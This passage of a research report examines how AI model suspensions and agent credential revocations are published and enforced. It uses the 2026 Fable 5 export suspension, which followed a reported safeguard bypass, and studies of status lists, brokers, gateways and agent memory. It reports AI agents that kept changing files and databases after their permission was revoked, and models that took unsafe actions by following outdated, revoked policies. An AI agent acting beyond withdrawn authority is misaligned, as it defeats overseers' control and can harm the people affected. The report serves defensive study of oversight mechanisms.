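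| Date in 2026 | Legal permission | Safety dispute | Fable 5 service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 June | No license needed | None in public | Running |
| 12 June, 5:21 to 9:59 p.m. | Foreign nationals need a license | The government suspects a bypass but gives no details | Still running for Willison |
| 13 to 25 June | The same | The two sides disagree about severity | Off for everyone |
| 26 to 29 June | Listed organizations may use Mythos 5; no change for Fable 5 | Lutnick accepts the safeguards for that limited return | Off |
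| 30 June | No license needed | Anthropic has a new safeguard; the old dispute remains | Off |
| From 1 July | The same | The same | Returning, host by host |

The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists the order as in force on 12 June and ended on 30 June. Those dates are right for the legal order, but service did not return until 1 July, so a hospital that planned around them would have expected it a day too early.

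Separate fields would also let the hospital respond differently to each problem. If a model is legal and undisputed but offline, the hospital needs a tested replacement. If the law forbids some of its staff to use a model that is still running, it has to restrict their accounts. If a safety finding is disputed, a person needs to read the evidence. During the suspension, an American hospital faced an offline model and a disputed safety finding at once. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, the hospital would have had to restrict its foreign staff's accounts.

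The word "suspended" would have conveyed none of this. It would also have looked the same as the end of a planned retirement, apart from the lack of warning.

### The same name with a new safeguard

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the reported technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

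The model kept its name after the suspension, although Classmethod's comparison of Bedrock before and after records the new classifier and an increase from two regions to five. AWS lists the model as anthropic.claude-fable-5, with no date or safeguard version in the name. The weights may not have changed either, so a hash of them might not have revealed the difference.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some customers complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks. These complaints did not come from a controlled test, but Anthropic confirmed that some routine programming tasks would now go to Opus 4.8. AWS advises customers to write software that treats a refusal as a normal response.

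An approval from 10 June might therefore be out of date on 1 July even if the new safeguard made the model safer. An issuer worried about cyberattacks would probably have been satisfied with the safeguard, but a hospital would want to know whether the software still finished its letters and which model wrote them. The hospital's earlier example record identified the model partly by its "standard safeguards". After June 2026, the record also needs to include the safeguards' version number, or at least a date.

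Anthropic gives new names to some later versions. Developers use the name claude-fable-5-2 for the latest one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers can see these upgrades in the name, but they may not see a change in safeguards between named versions.

### The "supply chain risk" label

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began earlier and concerned the company more than any one model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026 after the company refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The article says the label effectively banned the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

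The legal scope seems narrower than that. The formal designation in March relied on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which let agencies exclude risky suppliers from certain purchases. The first covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, and the second covers a broader range of information technology. A hospital without defense contracts could keep using Claude, and the designation contained no finding about discharge summaries or any other medical use.

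Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In late March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked part of the government's action. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. For at least a time, then, the designation was blocked under one law and in force under another, which a record reading only "supply chain risk: yes" would not have shown. Both rulings were preliminary, and later decisions may have changed the position.

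Informal remarks made the status even harder to follow. According to Gold, Trump told Axios in June that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat. The remark may have signaled a change of policy, but a remark in an interview doesn't withdraw a designation or a court order.

### A search every three months

Federal contractors can look up some banned suppliers on SAM.gov, the government's procurement website. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government issue orders that exclude a supplier or product from federal purchases. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, requires contractors to search SAM.gov for these orders at least once every three months, and to report within three business days if they find they have supplied something an order forbids. The clause took effect in December 2023, and the government has since been rewriting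 its procurement rules, so newer contracts may use a different number or wording.

The search duty probably didn't apply to Anthropic's designation. The duty covers orders under one section of procurement law, 41 U.S.C. 1323, but the Defense Department relied on the two other statutes. The clause didn't require anyone to enter the designation on SAM.gov as an exclusion order. A contractor could have searched on time, found nothing about Anthropic and still been unable to use Claude for some of its defense work. The June export control wouldn't have appeared in this search either, because it wasn't a procurement order.

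Suppose the government had instead issued a searchable order on the afternoon of 12 June. A contractor that had searched that morning would not have had to search again until 12 September, 92 days later. If it then took the full three business days allowed to report a banned product, the government would receive the report on 16 September, 96 days after the order. Any delay in posting the order on SAM.gov would add to this. If contractors' searches were spread evenly over the quarter, the average wait between the order and a contractor's next search would be about six and a half weeks.

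Contractors would often miss short orders. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a contractor that searched once every 92 days would have had about a one in five chance of searching while they were in force. Otherwise, it would have missed them unless the website also listed orders that had ended.

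## Status checks for AI agents: designs and tests

A federal contractor that searches SAM.gov once a quarter can easily miss a ban that lasts 18 days. For AI agents, even a few minutes between checks can be too long, because an agent may place an order or change a database every few seconds, and someone could withdraw its permission just before any of those actions. Engineers have proposed compact status lists, records that expire within minutes, and programs that check an agent's authority before every action. Most of this work is specifications and prototypes. Getting agents to act on a withdrawal seems harder than publishing it. In two sets of experiments from 2026, systems received and stored a revocation, but agents kept acting on the permission or policy it had withdrawn.

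### A valid signature on withdrawn authority

In the earlier example, the hospital's agent orders supplies from a wholesaler and presents a signed credential that sets out what it may buy. If the hospital revokes the credential, the agent's copy still has a genuine signature.

Web certificates can also be accepted after they are revoked, though there the danger comes mainly from thieves. An agent can misuse a revoked credential without any bad intent, for example if the notice never reached it, and there is no person watching who might remember that the budget changed yesterday. Suppose a hospital's agent places an order with a wholesaler every 30 seconds, and the wholesaler checks the credential's status once an hour. If the hospital revokes the credential just after a check, the agent can place about 120 more orders before the next one.

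### One bit per credential

In May 2025, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, finished a format for this kind of check called the Bitstring Status List. An issuer gives each credential a position in a long list of bits and sets the bit to 1 if it revokes the credential. The issuer signs the whole list, and relying parties can save a copy. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls the format privacy-preserving. Because the wholesaler downloads the whole list, the issuer can't tell which credential the wholesaler is checking, whereas an OCSP query identifies a single certificate.

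Suppose the hospital agent's credential gives the address of a list and the position 4,213. The list has 131,072 one-bit positions, the minimum the standard allows, so it takes up 16,384 bytes before compression. The wholesaler's software downloads the list and verifies its signature and date. It then divides 4,213 by 8, which gives 526 with a remainder of 5, so it reads bit 5 of byte 526, counting both from zero. If that byte is 00000100, bit 5 from the left is a 1, which means the hospital has revoked the credential and the software should refuse the order.

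The issuer and the wholesaler have to count bits from the same end. If the wholesaler counted from the right instead, it would read bit 5 of the same byte as 0 and accept the revoked credential.

A 0 means only that the issuer had not revoked the credential when it signed the list. The list is a block-list, so an agent that nobody has tested can have a 0. A single bit also can't show that a credential is under review or why it was revoked.

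### When to fetch a new copy

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a similar format for tokens, the small signed files that software uses to prove its permissions. It is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and was waiting for final editing in early November 2026. The format is meant to work for millions of tokens and to allow offline use.

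The draft includes a refresh time called "ttl" ("time to live"), the number of seconds a relying party can keep a copy of the list before it "SHOULD" fetch a fresh one, according to a review of the draft published by the IETF. In such standards, "should" is a strong recommendation and "must" is a requirement. The reviewer found it unclear whether this rule was just nice to have, and asked why the draft didn't use a stronger word.

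The wording matters during an outage. Suppose the issuer signs a list at 09:00 with a refresh time of one hour and an expiry time of 21:00. The wholesaler downloads it at once, the hospital revokes its agent's credential at 09:10, and the list server fails at 09:30. At 10:00 the wholesaler should fetch a new copy but can't. If it treats the refresh time as the list's maximum age, it stops accepting the credential at 10:00. If it treats the refresh time as advice and only the expiry time as binding, it could accept the revoked credential for another 11 hours.

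The refresh time limits only how long the relying party keeps its copy of the list, whereas a maximum age limits the time since the issuer signed the list.

### Records that expire within minutes

A status list helps only after the wholesaler has found the agent's credential and decided whether to trust its issuer. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide directory for this purpose, the NANDA index, in *Beyond DNS*. They expect billions or even trillions of agents, some of which move between servers every few seconds, and argue that the internet's domain name system updates too slowly for them.

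The index would store at most 120 bytes about each agent, so that it rarely needs updating. Each entry would give the agent's identifier and the address of a longer signed document called AgentFacts. That document would list what the agent can do, where to reach it, and any evaluations that an outside issuer vouches for. The agent's owner could update the document without changing the index. Issuers could withdraw their claims in AgentFacts through a status list like the W3C's.

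The addresses in AgentFacts would have different lifetimes depending on how often the agent moves.

| Kind of address | How long others may keep it |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 to 6 hours |
| Rotating | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Chosen for each request | 30 to 60 seconds |

These times apply to the agent's location. Its credentials would last less than five minutes, which according to Raskar and colleagues allows revocation in under a second. That speed is best read as a design goal. A short lifetime alone can't achieve it, because a wholesaler that checks only the expiry time could accept a revoked credential for almost five minutes. To refuse it within a second, the wholesaler would have to query the issuer before each order or be notified of the revocation immediately, and both depend on a working connection.

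Companies could also keep their agents in their own directories, with the index listing only a pointer to the company. A relying party would then have to ask the company about an agent's status, and the authors expect the index to have poorer information about such agents. An agent could therefore be missing from the index for an innocent reason, as in the EU database.

### A number that cancels every approval

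*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a design for a broker, a program that makes changes to computer systems on behalf of AI agents. The agents have no credentials of their own for making these changes. When an agent proposes opening a port in a firewall, for example, an approval service examines the proposal and signs a certificate describing that exact change. The agent sends the certificate to the broker, which checks it, obtains a temporary credential for that change only, and makes the change.

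The broker checks the certificate against a single number, called the revocation epoch, instead of a list of revocations. A central service keeps this number, and every certificate includes the epoch that was current when the service approved it. If the epoch was 41 at approval and is now 42, the broker refuses the change.

This makes the check very simple, but raising the number cancels every unused certificate, including those with nothing wrong, and the affected agents then have to apply again. The method is better suited to emergencies than to withdrawing one agent's permission.

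If the broker can't get the current number, it assumes that the number has risen and refuses the request. The paper describes this as the rule for two high-assurance levels, L3 and L4, though the prototype seems to apply it to every request. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the broker's connection and keep using old certificates, which is the same reasoning Langley applied to browsers.

The prototype fetches the number every five seconds and saves it for five seconds. In tests, it began refusing all requests at most 5.2 seconds after a revocation, and 2.6 seconds after on average. The average is about what one would expect because a revocation comes on average halfway between two queries. A broker that loses its connection keeps accepting certificates until its saved number expires, so the five seconds also act as a short grace period. In a simulated loss of connection, the broker refused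 all 1,000 requests made after the number expired.

The check adds very little time. The table gives the median delays when the broker changed settings on two kinds of cloud system.

| | Kubernetes, which manages programs on a group of servers | AWS firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Change without the broker | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Delay the broker adds | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Part of that delay spent checking that the system hasn't changed since approval | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
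| Part spent getting a temporary credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |

Comparing the revocation number took 0.03 milliseconds with a saved copy and 2.4 milliseconds when the broker had to fetch it. The paper's conclusion gives the AWS delay as 195 milliseconds instead of 136.9, without explaining the difference. Either delay would be acceptable for a firewall change, and the status check is a tiny part of both.

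Saving the number is more useful for reducing load on the central service than for saving time, as a fresh query takes only 2.4 milliseconds. A thousand brokers each querying every five seconds would send the service 200 queries a second. He and Yu warn that large deployments may need more caching, which would make revocations slower to take effect.

The 5.2 seconds also apply only to new requests. AWS temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so one that the broker obtained just before a revocation stays valid for almost 15 minutes afterward. The broker limits what such a credential can do, and the agent never receives it, but anyone who stole it could use it within those limits.

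These results come from a research prototype that its own designers tested. The designers measured the delays on live cloud services but simulated the network failures. The broker also has no way to check whether an approved change is a good idea, so it will carry out a harmful change if the approval service approves one by mistake.

### Freshness at the moment of use

*Provable Authority*, a white paper by five executives of ChainIT, an identity and payments company, describes the company's own design. The paper covers payments by people as well as agents and reports no measurements. Its rule for old information is more detailed than the broker's, because it sets a separate maximum age for each fact behind a decision.

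Blackburn and colleagues judge freshness at the "reliance event", the moment when someone is about to act on the information. A check from when the agent signed up, or from when it logged in that morning, doesn't count unless it is still recent enough for this payment. The first of two tests concerns the status list:

current time − time the list was issued ≤ the smaller of the risk limit and the policy limit

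The second test applies a similar limit to every piece of evidence. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to pay a supplier using a status list issued 40 minutes ago. If the limit for a payment of this risk is 60 minutes but the hospital's own policy allows only 30, the list is stale. Even with a new list, the payment would not go through if the hospital required a sanctions check no more than a day old and the latest one was from last week.

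The second test would catch the problem in the hospital's record for Model K, which was six hours old but was based on tests more than a year old. None of the other agent designs here limits the age of the evidence so explicitly. However, the formula measures age from the evidence's "effective time", which the paper doesn't define. If that means the date a fact became true, a supplier's license from 2021 would fail a 30-day limit even if the licensing office had confirmed it yesterday.

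The amount of checking depends on the payment's risk. A small payment to a known supplier can rely on a saved list. An ordinary payment needs a more recent list, and a live check if the evidence has changed. A payment that is irreversible or goes to a new supplier always needs a live check. The paper leaves the time limits to each organization.

If the information is too old, the outcome is "Stale/Unknown", and the software must hold the payment, send it to a person or refuse it, depending on the risk. It must not assume that the last good answer still applies. The software also records how old the list was, how old it was allowed to be and why that was acceptable, so an auditor can check whether an offline decision followed the rules. The paper acknowledges that anyone who accepts a saved list also accepts the risk that a revocation has occurred since the issuer signed it.

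### Delivered, stored and not enforced

All these designs assume that a revocation takes effect once it arrives. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested that assumption on 16 rented servers. Eight of them each ran a gateway, a program that decides whether an agent may use a tool, such as a file store or a database. To save time, each gateway kept its own copy of the agents' permissions. Two other servers, the receivers, accepted revocations from the central login system, and each passed them on to four gateways.

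The researchers revoked an agent's permission and then had software send 225 requests that the gateways were supposed to refuse. Under normal conditions, the gateways refused all of them. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its four gateways and left everything else running.

| Stage of the revocation | What happened with the connection blocked |
|---|---|
| The login system records it | Yes |
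| The login system puts it in the queue for sending | Yes |
| Both receivers acknowledge it | Yes |
| Both receivers store it | Yes |
| Every gateway starts refusing the agent | Only four of the eight did |
| No forbidden request takes effect | 112 of the 225 took effect |

The revocation looked complete to the login system because both receivers had acknowledged it. Yet the four cut-off gateways accepted every request, and each request changed a file or a database. When the connection was restored, the gateways went back to refusing every request. The researchers repeated the sequence 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of servers they built, with the same result every time.

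Just under 50% of requests got through because half of the gateways depended on the blocked receiver. That share follows from the test's layout, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The test does show that four of the six stages can succeed while half of the system fails to enforce the revocation.

A program that monitors only the first four stages cannot detect a gateway that misses a revocation. If both receivers store the revocation but one gateway misses it and lets a request through, the program has the same information as it would if every gateway had received the message. It must therefore give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. It needs confirmation from each gateway and a separate check of the files and databases.

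Liu, Yu and Zhang built a monitor that does this and tested it on eight cases. Counting storage by the receiver as completion gave seven false reports of success, and counting the gateways' confirmations as completion gave five. The full monitor gave none, though the researchers had designed the cases themselves. Its verdict covers only the gateways and requests on its list, for a limited time, so an unregistered gateway could still be letting the agent in.

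In another test, a working AI agent replaced the scripted requests. The researchers gave it ten tasks and revoked its permission after its first use of a tool. When the revocation was enforced, the agent made 31 more attempts, and all of them failed. When the revocation was stored but not passed on, the agent made 344 more requests and changed files or databases 145 times. It completed few of the tasks in either case, so the test shows more about what a revoked agent can still do than about how well it does its tasks.

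Acknowledging a revocation can even prevent a receiver from correcting a failure to act on it. Receivers in these experiments could also request pending revocations from the login system, but once a receiver had acknowledged a message, the system no longer counted it as pending and wouldn't send it again. The hospital would do better to keep each suspension in the queue until every ward's software has confirmed that it has stopped using the model.

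### Revoked facts in an agent's memory

An agent can also retrieve an outdated status from its own memory. Many agents use a memory system, a database that stores facts from earlier work and finds the relevant ones for a new task. When a fact changes, some of these systems keep the old version and mark it as no longer valid, so people can reconstruct what the agent knew at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether that mark stops the system from giving the agent the old fact.

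The researchers put two contradictory facts into each of five memory systems. In eight of the nine scenarios, the facts were an old policy that allowed something harmful and a new policy that forbade it. For example, one old policy let staff send personal data to outside companies. An AI model then received whatever the memory system returned for an ordinary question and had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers tested nine models and repeated each combination ten times.

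The five systems behaved differently:

| Memory system | What happened to the revoked policy |
|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it by default, ranked above the new policy |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default; returned it, ranked first, with that filter switched off |
| Zep | Marked some old policies as revoked and returned them, but hid the mark from the application |
| cognee and langmem | Kept no revoked record when the researchers replaced the policy directly |

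When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text and left the software to detect it, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both the old and new policies and marked neither as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four scenarios, and Zep did so in six.

The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%) on Graphiti and on mem0 without its filter. When the researchers made the memory system leave out revoked records, the number fell to zero. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts only lowered the rate to 37%, because the text they received didn't show which of the two policies was outdated. Both memory systems had returned that information, but the researchers' software gave the models only the policy text, as applications normally do.

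The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong, because mem0's default filter withheld every record marked as expired. The 43% rate depends heavily on the scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves. It was 81% in the four scenarios without a safety rule in the model's instructions and 13% in the five with one, with most of that 13% coming from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

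Filtering out revoked records can miss new records based on them, which matters for a safety registry. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy and the researchers saved its decision as a new fact. That fact was not marked as revoked, so the filter let it through, and the next agent took the unsafe action in 72% of cases. When Graphiti's own software selected what to save, it dropped most of these decisions, and the rate of unsafe actions was about 8%.

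Consulting a second agent helped little. The researchers had it answer its own question from the same memory, without a filter, and it chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 cases where the first agent had done so.

Suppose the hospital's agent noted in October that Model K was approved, then wrote "use Model K for all discharge letters" in its winter plan. If Model K were suspended in November, the note would be marked as revoked, but the plan would stay the same. The hospital would also have to find and withdraw any conclusions based on the note, or have its software check the registry before each letter instead of relying on the agent's memory.

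Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It withholds records marked as revoked. Where there are no marks, it looks for pairs of contradictory facts and withholds the older fact in each pair. When it had no dates, an early version inferred age from the order of the search results. On one system, it withheld the new policy and kept the old one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from zero to 100%. The current version keeps both facts and reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

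### What refusing costs

A rule that refuses requests whenever the status is unknown stops the agents every time the status service goes down. If the hospital's agent places an order every 30 seconds and the service is down for an hour, the rule blocks about 120 orders, most of them probably legitimate. The same number could wrongly go through if the wholesaler checked the status only once an hour.

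Liu, Yu and Zhang compared ten ways of handling revocation in a computer model of 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which stopped receiving revocations. Checking the status before every request and refusing if the check failed reduced availability for legitimate requests by 20% and needed 600 messages per gateway. The best alternative sent revocations out immediately and let gateways that had missed one get it from other gateways or a shared log. It did not reduce availability, needed eight messages per gateway and let through fewer than one forbidden request per gateway. When half of the gateways stopped receiving revocations, it still let through fewer than two per gateway, but it exceeded the limit on messages that the researchers had set in advance. These figures come from simplified models of each method, so real products could do better or worse.

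Refusals also happen when every server is working. He and Yu's broker checks whether the system has changed since the approval, and on its strictest setting it refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Harmless changes, such as a new description or label, caused some of these refusals. The agent can apply again, but a hospital that needs a change quickly may have to wait for a second approval.

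He and Yu accept that the broker is a single point of failure, since no agent can change anything while it is down. They propose running several copies in different places, which adds considerable cost. In an emergency, an authorized person can also sign an override under a separate policy. The broker then makes the change, sends an alert and keeps a permanent record. Agents cannot use this override, and it works only if someone with the right key is available and understands the change well enough to approve it without the usual checks.

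*Provable Authority* is stricter about human approval. A manager's approval can satisfy a rule that requires approval, but it can't replace a fresh status, because the payment must pass every test. If the status service is down, a payment to a new supplier waits even if the finance director wants to send it. The design allows manual changes to the risk level, so the hospital could reclassify the payment as lower risk and use a saved list, but the software would record who made the change.

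## How old a status may be, and when to stop without one

Blackburn and colleagues let a small payment rely on an older status record than a large one, but leave each organization to choose the limits. A hospital needs to set its own limits for the tool that drafts discharge summaries, based on how often a model's status changes, how much harm would come from relying on an outdated status, and how much would come from stopping the tool. With the invented figures below, the hospital could keep using the tool for more than three days during an ordinary outage, but for only about 11 minutes if someone might be blocking the status check.

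### Who sets the limit

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that party runs the risk if the decision is wrong. In his example, an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which it can't get if the company publishes its list of revoked certificates only once a week.

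Rivest wanted to do without certificate revocation lists. The acceptor would set a maximum age for certificates, such as one week, and the person presenting a certificate would have to obtain one recent enough to meet it. Websites later did something similar by sending a status response along with their certificates, a practice called stapling.

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “Can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, replied that much of this argument depends on where people use the lists, and that lists are the most efficient method in some settings. According to Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed who bears the risk. A shopper who sends a card number to a fake shop has only limited liability, while the real shop may lose its reputation.

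Li and Feigenbaum mostly side with Rivest. A shop can recommend a limit, but it can't make the shopper follow it. They add that nobody can demand fresher information than the issuer produces, so a daily list can't satisfy an hourly limit. An insurer that covers the shopper's losses has the most at stake. It can't intervene during the purchase, but it can refuse to pay unless she proves that she kept to its limit.

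Rivest's reasoning doesn't fit the hospital well, because the hospital accepts the record but its patients suffer most of the harm. Like the gun dealer, the hospital may be tempted to accept too much risk on behalf of others. A regulator or insurer could set a maximum age for the record for each use and let the hospital choose a shorter one.

An insurer would also need to know what the record showed on the day in question. Li and Feigenbaum advise against letting authorities put certificates "on hold" and later restore them, because an auditor then has to reconstruct every change. They would instead revoke the certificate and issue a new one. An AI registry would struggle to avoid temporary suspensions, as the case of Fable 5 shows, so it should keep a dated log of all changes. If the hospital learned of a suspension late, it could use the log to find the letters it had drafted since the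 suspension began and have a clinician reread them.

### What an issuer can promise

Rivest proposed that a certificate go through three phases. The issuer guarantees it until one date, expects it to stay good until a later date, and treats it as expired after that. During the middle, "probable" phase, an acceptor can use the certificate if little is at risk and otherwise ask for a newer one.

A safety issuer can't honestly offer a long guaranteed phase. An hour after the issuer signs Model K's approval, an evaluator might discover that the model leaves out drug allergies, and a guarantee would keep the bad approval in force. The probable phase is more useful because it suits a hospital that sets different maximum ages for leaflets and for letters about medication.

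Li and Feigenbaum suggest reading a certificate as a statement of what its issuer believed at a particular time. On this reading, the hospital's record means that at 02:00 on Monday the agency believed Model K's approval to be valid until its end date. This stays true even if the agency changes its mind on Tuesday, so the hospital only has to decide whether 02:00 on Monday is recent enough.

### Proving that a record is recent

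The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard for devices that prove what software they are running, describes three ways to establish when someone produced a statement. All three would work for a safety registry.

The simplest way to check a record's age is with a signed timestamp. The hospital subtracts the time on the record from the time on its own clock and compares the result with its limit. Both the hospital's clock and the clock used for the timestamp have to be right. If the hospital's clock is two hours slow, a 25-hour-old record appears to be 23 hours old and passes a 24-hour limit.

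The second is a challenge, in which the hospital sends the registry an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the registry signs it together with the model's status. Since the registry couldn't have known the number earlier, the hospital knows that the signature is new, even without a reliable clock. A challenge needs a working connection and an extra exchange of messages, and it shows the registry which model the hospital is asking about. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) uses this method in requests for certificates. In one variant, the relying party itself checks the number.

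The third method divides time into periods. A distributor sends everyone a new identifier for each period, perhaps every hour, and the registry includes the latest one in whatever it signs. The hospital accepts records with the current identifier, or one of the last few in case a new one arrives late. Unlike the number in He and Yu's broker, which goes up when someone revokes an approval, the identifier changes on a schedule. Only the distributor needs a clock, and thousands of hospitals can use the same signed table. But if an attacker stops new identifiers from reaching a hospital, old records still look current there. The hospital should therefore treat an overdue identifier as a failed check.

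A new signature can also cover old facts, such as Model K's year-old tests. Under the IETF standard, the signer is responsible for checking that the facts are still current, and each claim can have its own timestamp. A status may still change just after the registry signs, and the standard's goal here is only to make that gap small enough for the relying party.

### Replaying an old approval

Someone who controls the hospital's connection can replay a genuine "approved" record issued before a suspension until the record expires. An attacker can do the same with a saved "good" answer about a web certificate.

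The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, defends against two versions of this attack. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies a file older than one the victim has already seen. Each file therefore has a version number, and the software rejects any file with a lower number than the last one it accepted. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same files, so the victim never learns that newer ones exist. The Update Framework's *Security* states the principle behind the defense: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

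In practice, an automated process frequently signs a small file that identifies the latest version of everything else. If that file has expired, the software stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack.

A model registry could copy this design. Suppose the agency signs its full table of approvals once a day with a key that it keeps offline. Every ten minutes, a server signs a small file that contains the table's version number and hash and expires after 30 minutes. The hospital downloads the small file at each check and the table only when the version changes. An attacker could present an old table as current for at most half an hour after the server last signed for it. Someone who stole the server's key could keep the old table in use until the table itself expired, but couldn't add a model to it.

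Keeping the main key offline would slow down suspensions, since someone would have to fetch it each time. The Update Framework lets the holder of one key authorize another key to sign only certain files. The agency could therefore keep a second key online that can sign only a list of suspensions. Anyone who stole that key could interrupt a hospital's work but couldn't approve a dangerous model.

Version numbers don't protect a hospital that has just installed the software, because it has no earlier version to compare against. It has to rely on the expiry time. The Update Framework also requires software to notice when it can't get updates, but leaves the response to whoever builds the application.

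### Serving old data during an outage

Engineers have written down such a response for the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. Servers called resolvers save each answer for a period set by the name's owner. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood) recommends capping that period at seven days. If a resolver then can't refresh the answer, it may keep using the old one. The paper suggests a limit of one to three more days, so an answer could be ten days old.

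They justify this by saying that "stale bread is better than no bread", since most addresses don't change during an outage. Akamai has used the method since 2011, and they report that it kept failures from becoming major incidents.

A hospital could adopt the method's conditions. A resolver first tries to refresh old data, and usually waits 1.8 seconds before using its saved copy. It keeps trying in the background, but contacts a failing server at most once every 30 seconds. A reply that a name doesn't exist replaces the old answer at once, but an error message doesn't. Similarly, a hospital should replace its saved status if the registry replies "suspended", but not if it returns an error.

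The reply "refused" caused disagreement because it could mean either that someone had deliberately taken a name down or that a server was badly configured. Lawrence and colleagues let software makers decide how to treat it. A registry can avoid this ambiguity by using a separate, signed reply for suspensions.

Two choices in the DNS standard on stale data suit DNS better than a safety registry. The standard concedes that attackers could knock out servers to keep old data in use, but says that anyone able to do this could probably do much worse. But someone who wants a suspended model to keep running may need only an old approval. The engineers who developed the standard also rejected a proposal to label stale answers, judging it too much bother for too little value. A clinician reading a model's draft would have good reason to want such a label on the model's status.

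The limit of one to three days is based on how long outages last and how long people take to repair them, not on how an outdated answer could harm a patient.

### How often to check

A simple model can bring the harm into the decision. It doesn't come from the literature, and all of its values are invented.

Let c be the cost of one check, r the rate at which the model's status changes for the worse, and h the harm per hour of using the model after such a change. If the hospital checks every T hours, checking costs c/T per hour. A change comes on average halfway between two checks, so the hospital misses it for T/2 hours. The total is

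cost per hour = c/T + rhT/2

Frequent checks raise the first term and infrequent ones raise the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a check costs one cent, the status worsens twice a year and the harm is $5,000 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so r is 2/8,760, or about 0.00023 per hour, and rh is about $1.14. The best interval is √(0.02/1.14), or about 0.13 hours (8 minutes).

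The last column of the table adds a 12-hour publication delay, which is the average if a registry publishes changes once a day.

| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Harm from late discovery, per hour | Total | Total with a 12-hour publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.60 | $0.01 | $0.61 | $14.31 |
| 8 minutes | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.15 | $13.85 |
| 1 hour | $0.01 | $0.57 | $0.58 | $14.28 |
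| 24 hours | under $0.01 | $13.70 | $13.70 | $27.40 |

The publication delay costs rh × 12, or about $13.70 an hour, compared with $0.15 for the checks and their lag. Once the hospital checks every hour, checking more often hardly reduces the total. Money would be better spent on shortening the registry's delay. Each hour cut from it saves this one hospital $10,000 a year, while all the hospital's checks and their lag cost about $1,300 a year. In the earlier example, the issuer took 30 hours to decide on a suspension, which would cost even more, about $34 an hour at these values.

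The hospital can choose an interval without knowing r accurately. If the status worsened only once every two years, the best interval would be 16 minutes, and checking every 8 minutes would waste about two cents an hour.

### How long to carry on

When the checks stop working, the hospital has to compare the risk of continuing with the cost of stopping. Let s be the cost of an hour without the tool, mainly doctors' time. The hospital should continue while

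chance that the status has worsened × h < s

Over short periods, that chance is about r multiplied by the hours since the last good answer, so the hospital can continue for about s/(rh) hours. If stopping costs $100 an hour, that is 100/1.14, or about 88 hours. By then there is a 2% chance that the status has worsened, and 2% of $5,000 is $100.

The 88 hours start at the last good answer, so they limit both the grace period and the age of a status during an outage. A publication delay uses up some of that time, because the last good answer may already have been out of date. With a 12-hour delay, about 76 hours remain.

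Like any grace period, this one does not help with a model that never had a record, because r does not indicate whether the model was suitable in the first place.

### When someone may be blocking the check

The 88-hour figure holds only if the connection fails for reasons unrelated to the model's status. An attacker may block the connection to hide that status, in which case the failure is itself evidence about the status. Langley dismissed certificate checks that fail open on ImperialViolet because an attacker can block them in the same way.

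Suppose ordinary faults stop one check in 1,000, but someone who wanted to keep a suspended model running would manage to block half of them. A failed check is then 500 times likelier if the status is bad. One hour after the last good answer, the chance of a change was about 0.023% before the hospital considered the failure. The failure multiplies the odds by 500:

500 × 0.00023 ≈ 0.114, and 0.114/1.114 ≈ 10%

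The expected harm of continuing is about $510 an hour, five times the cost of stopping, so the hospital should stop. The break-even point comes after roughly 11 minutes instead of 88 hours. With a check every 8 minutes, one can be missed but not two.

This reasoning is much weaker when the registry is unreliable. Chung and colleagues reported that 1.7% of queries to certificate responders failed. At that rate, a failed check would be only about 30 times more likely if the model's status were bad than if it were good, and the hospital could continue for about three hours. Regular outages therefore inconvenience users and also make it harder to tell when an attacker has caused a failure.

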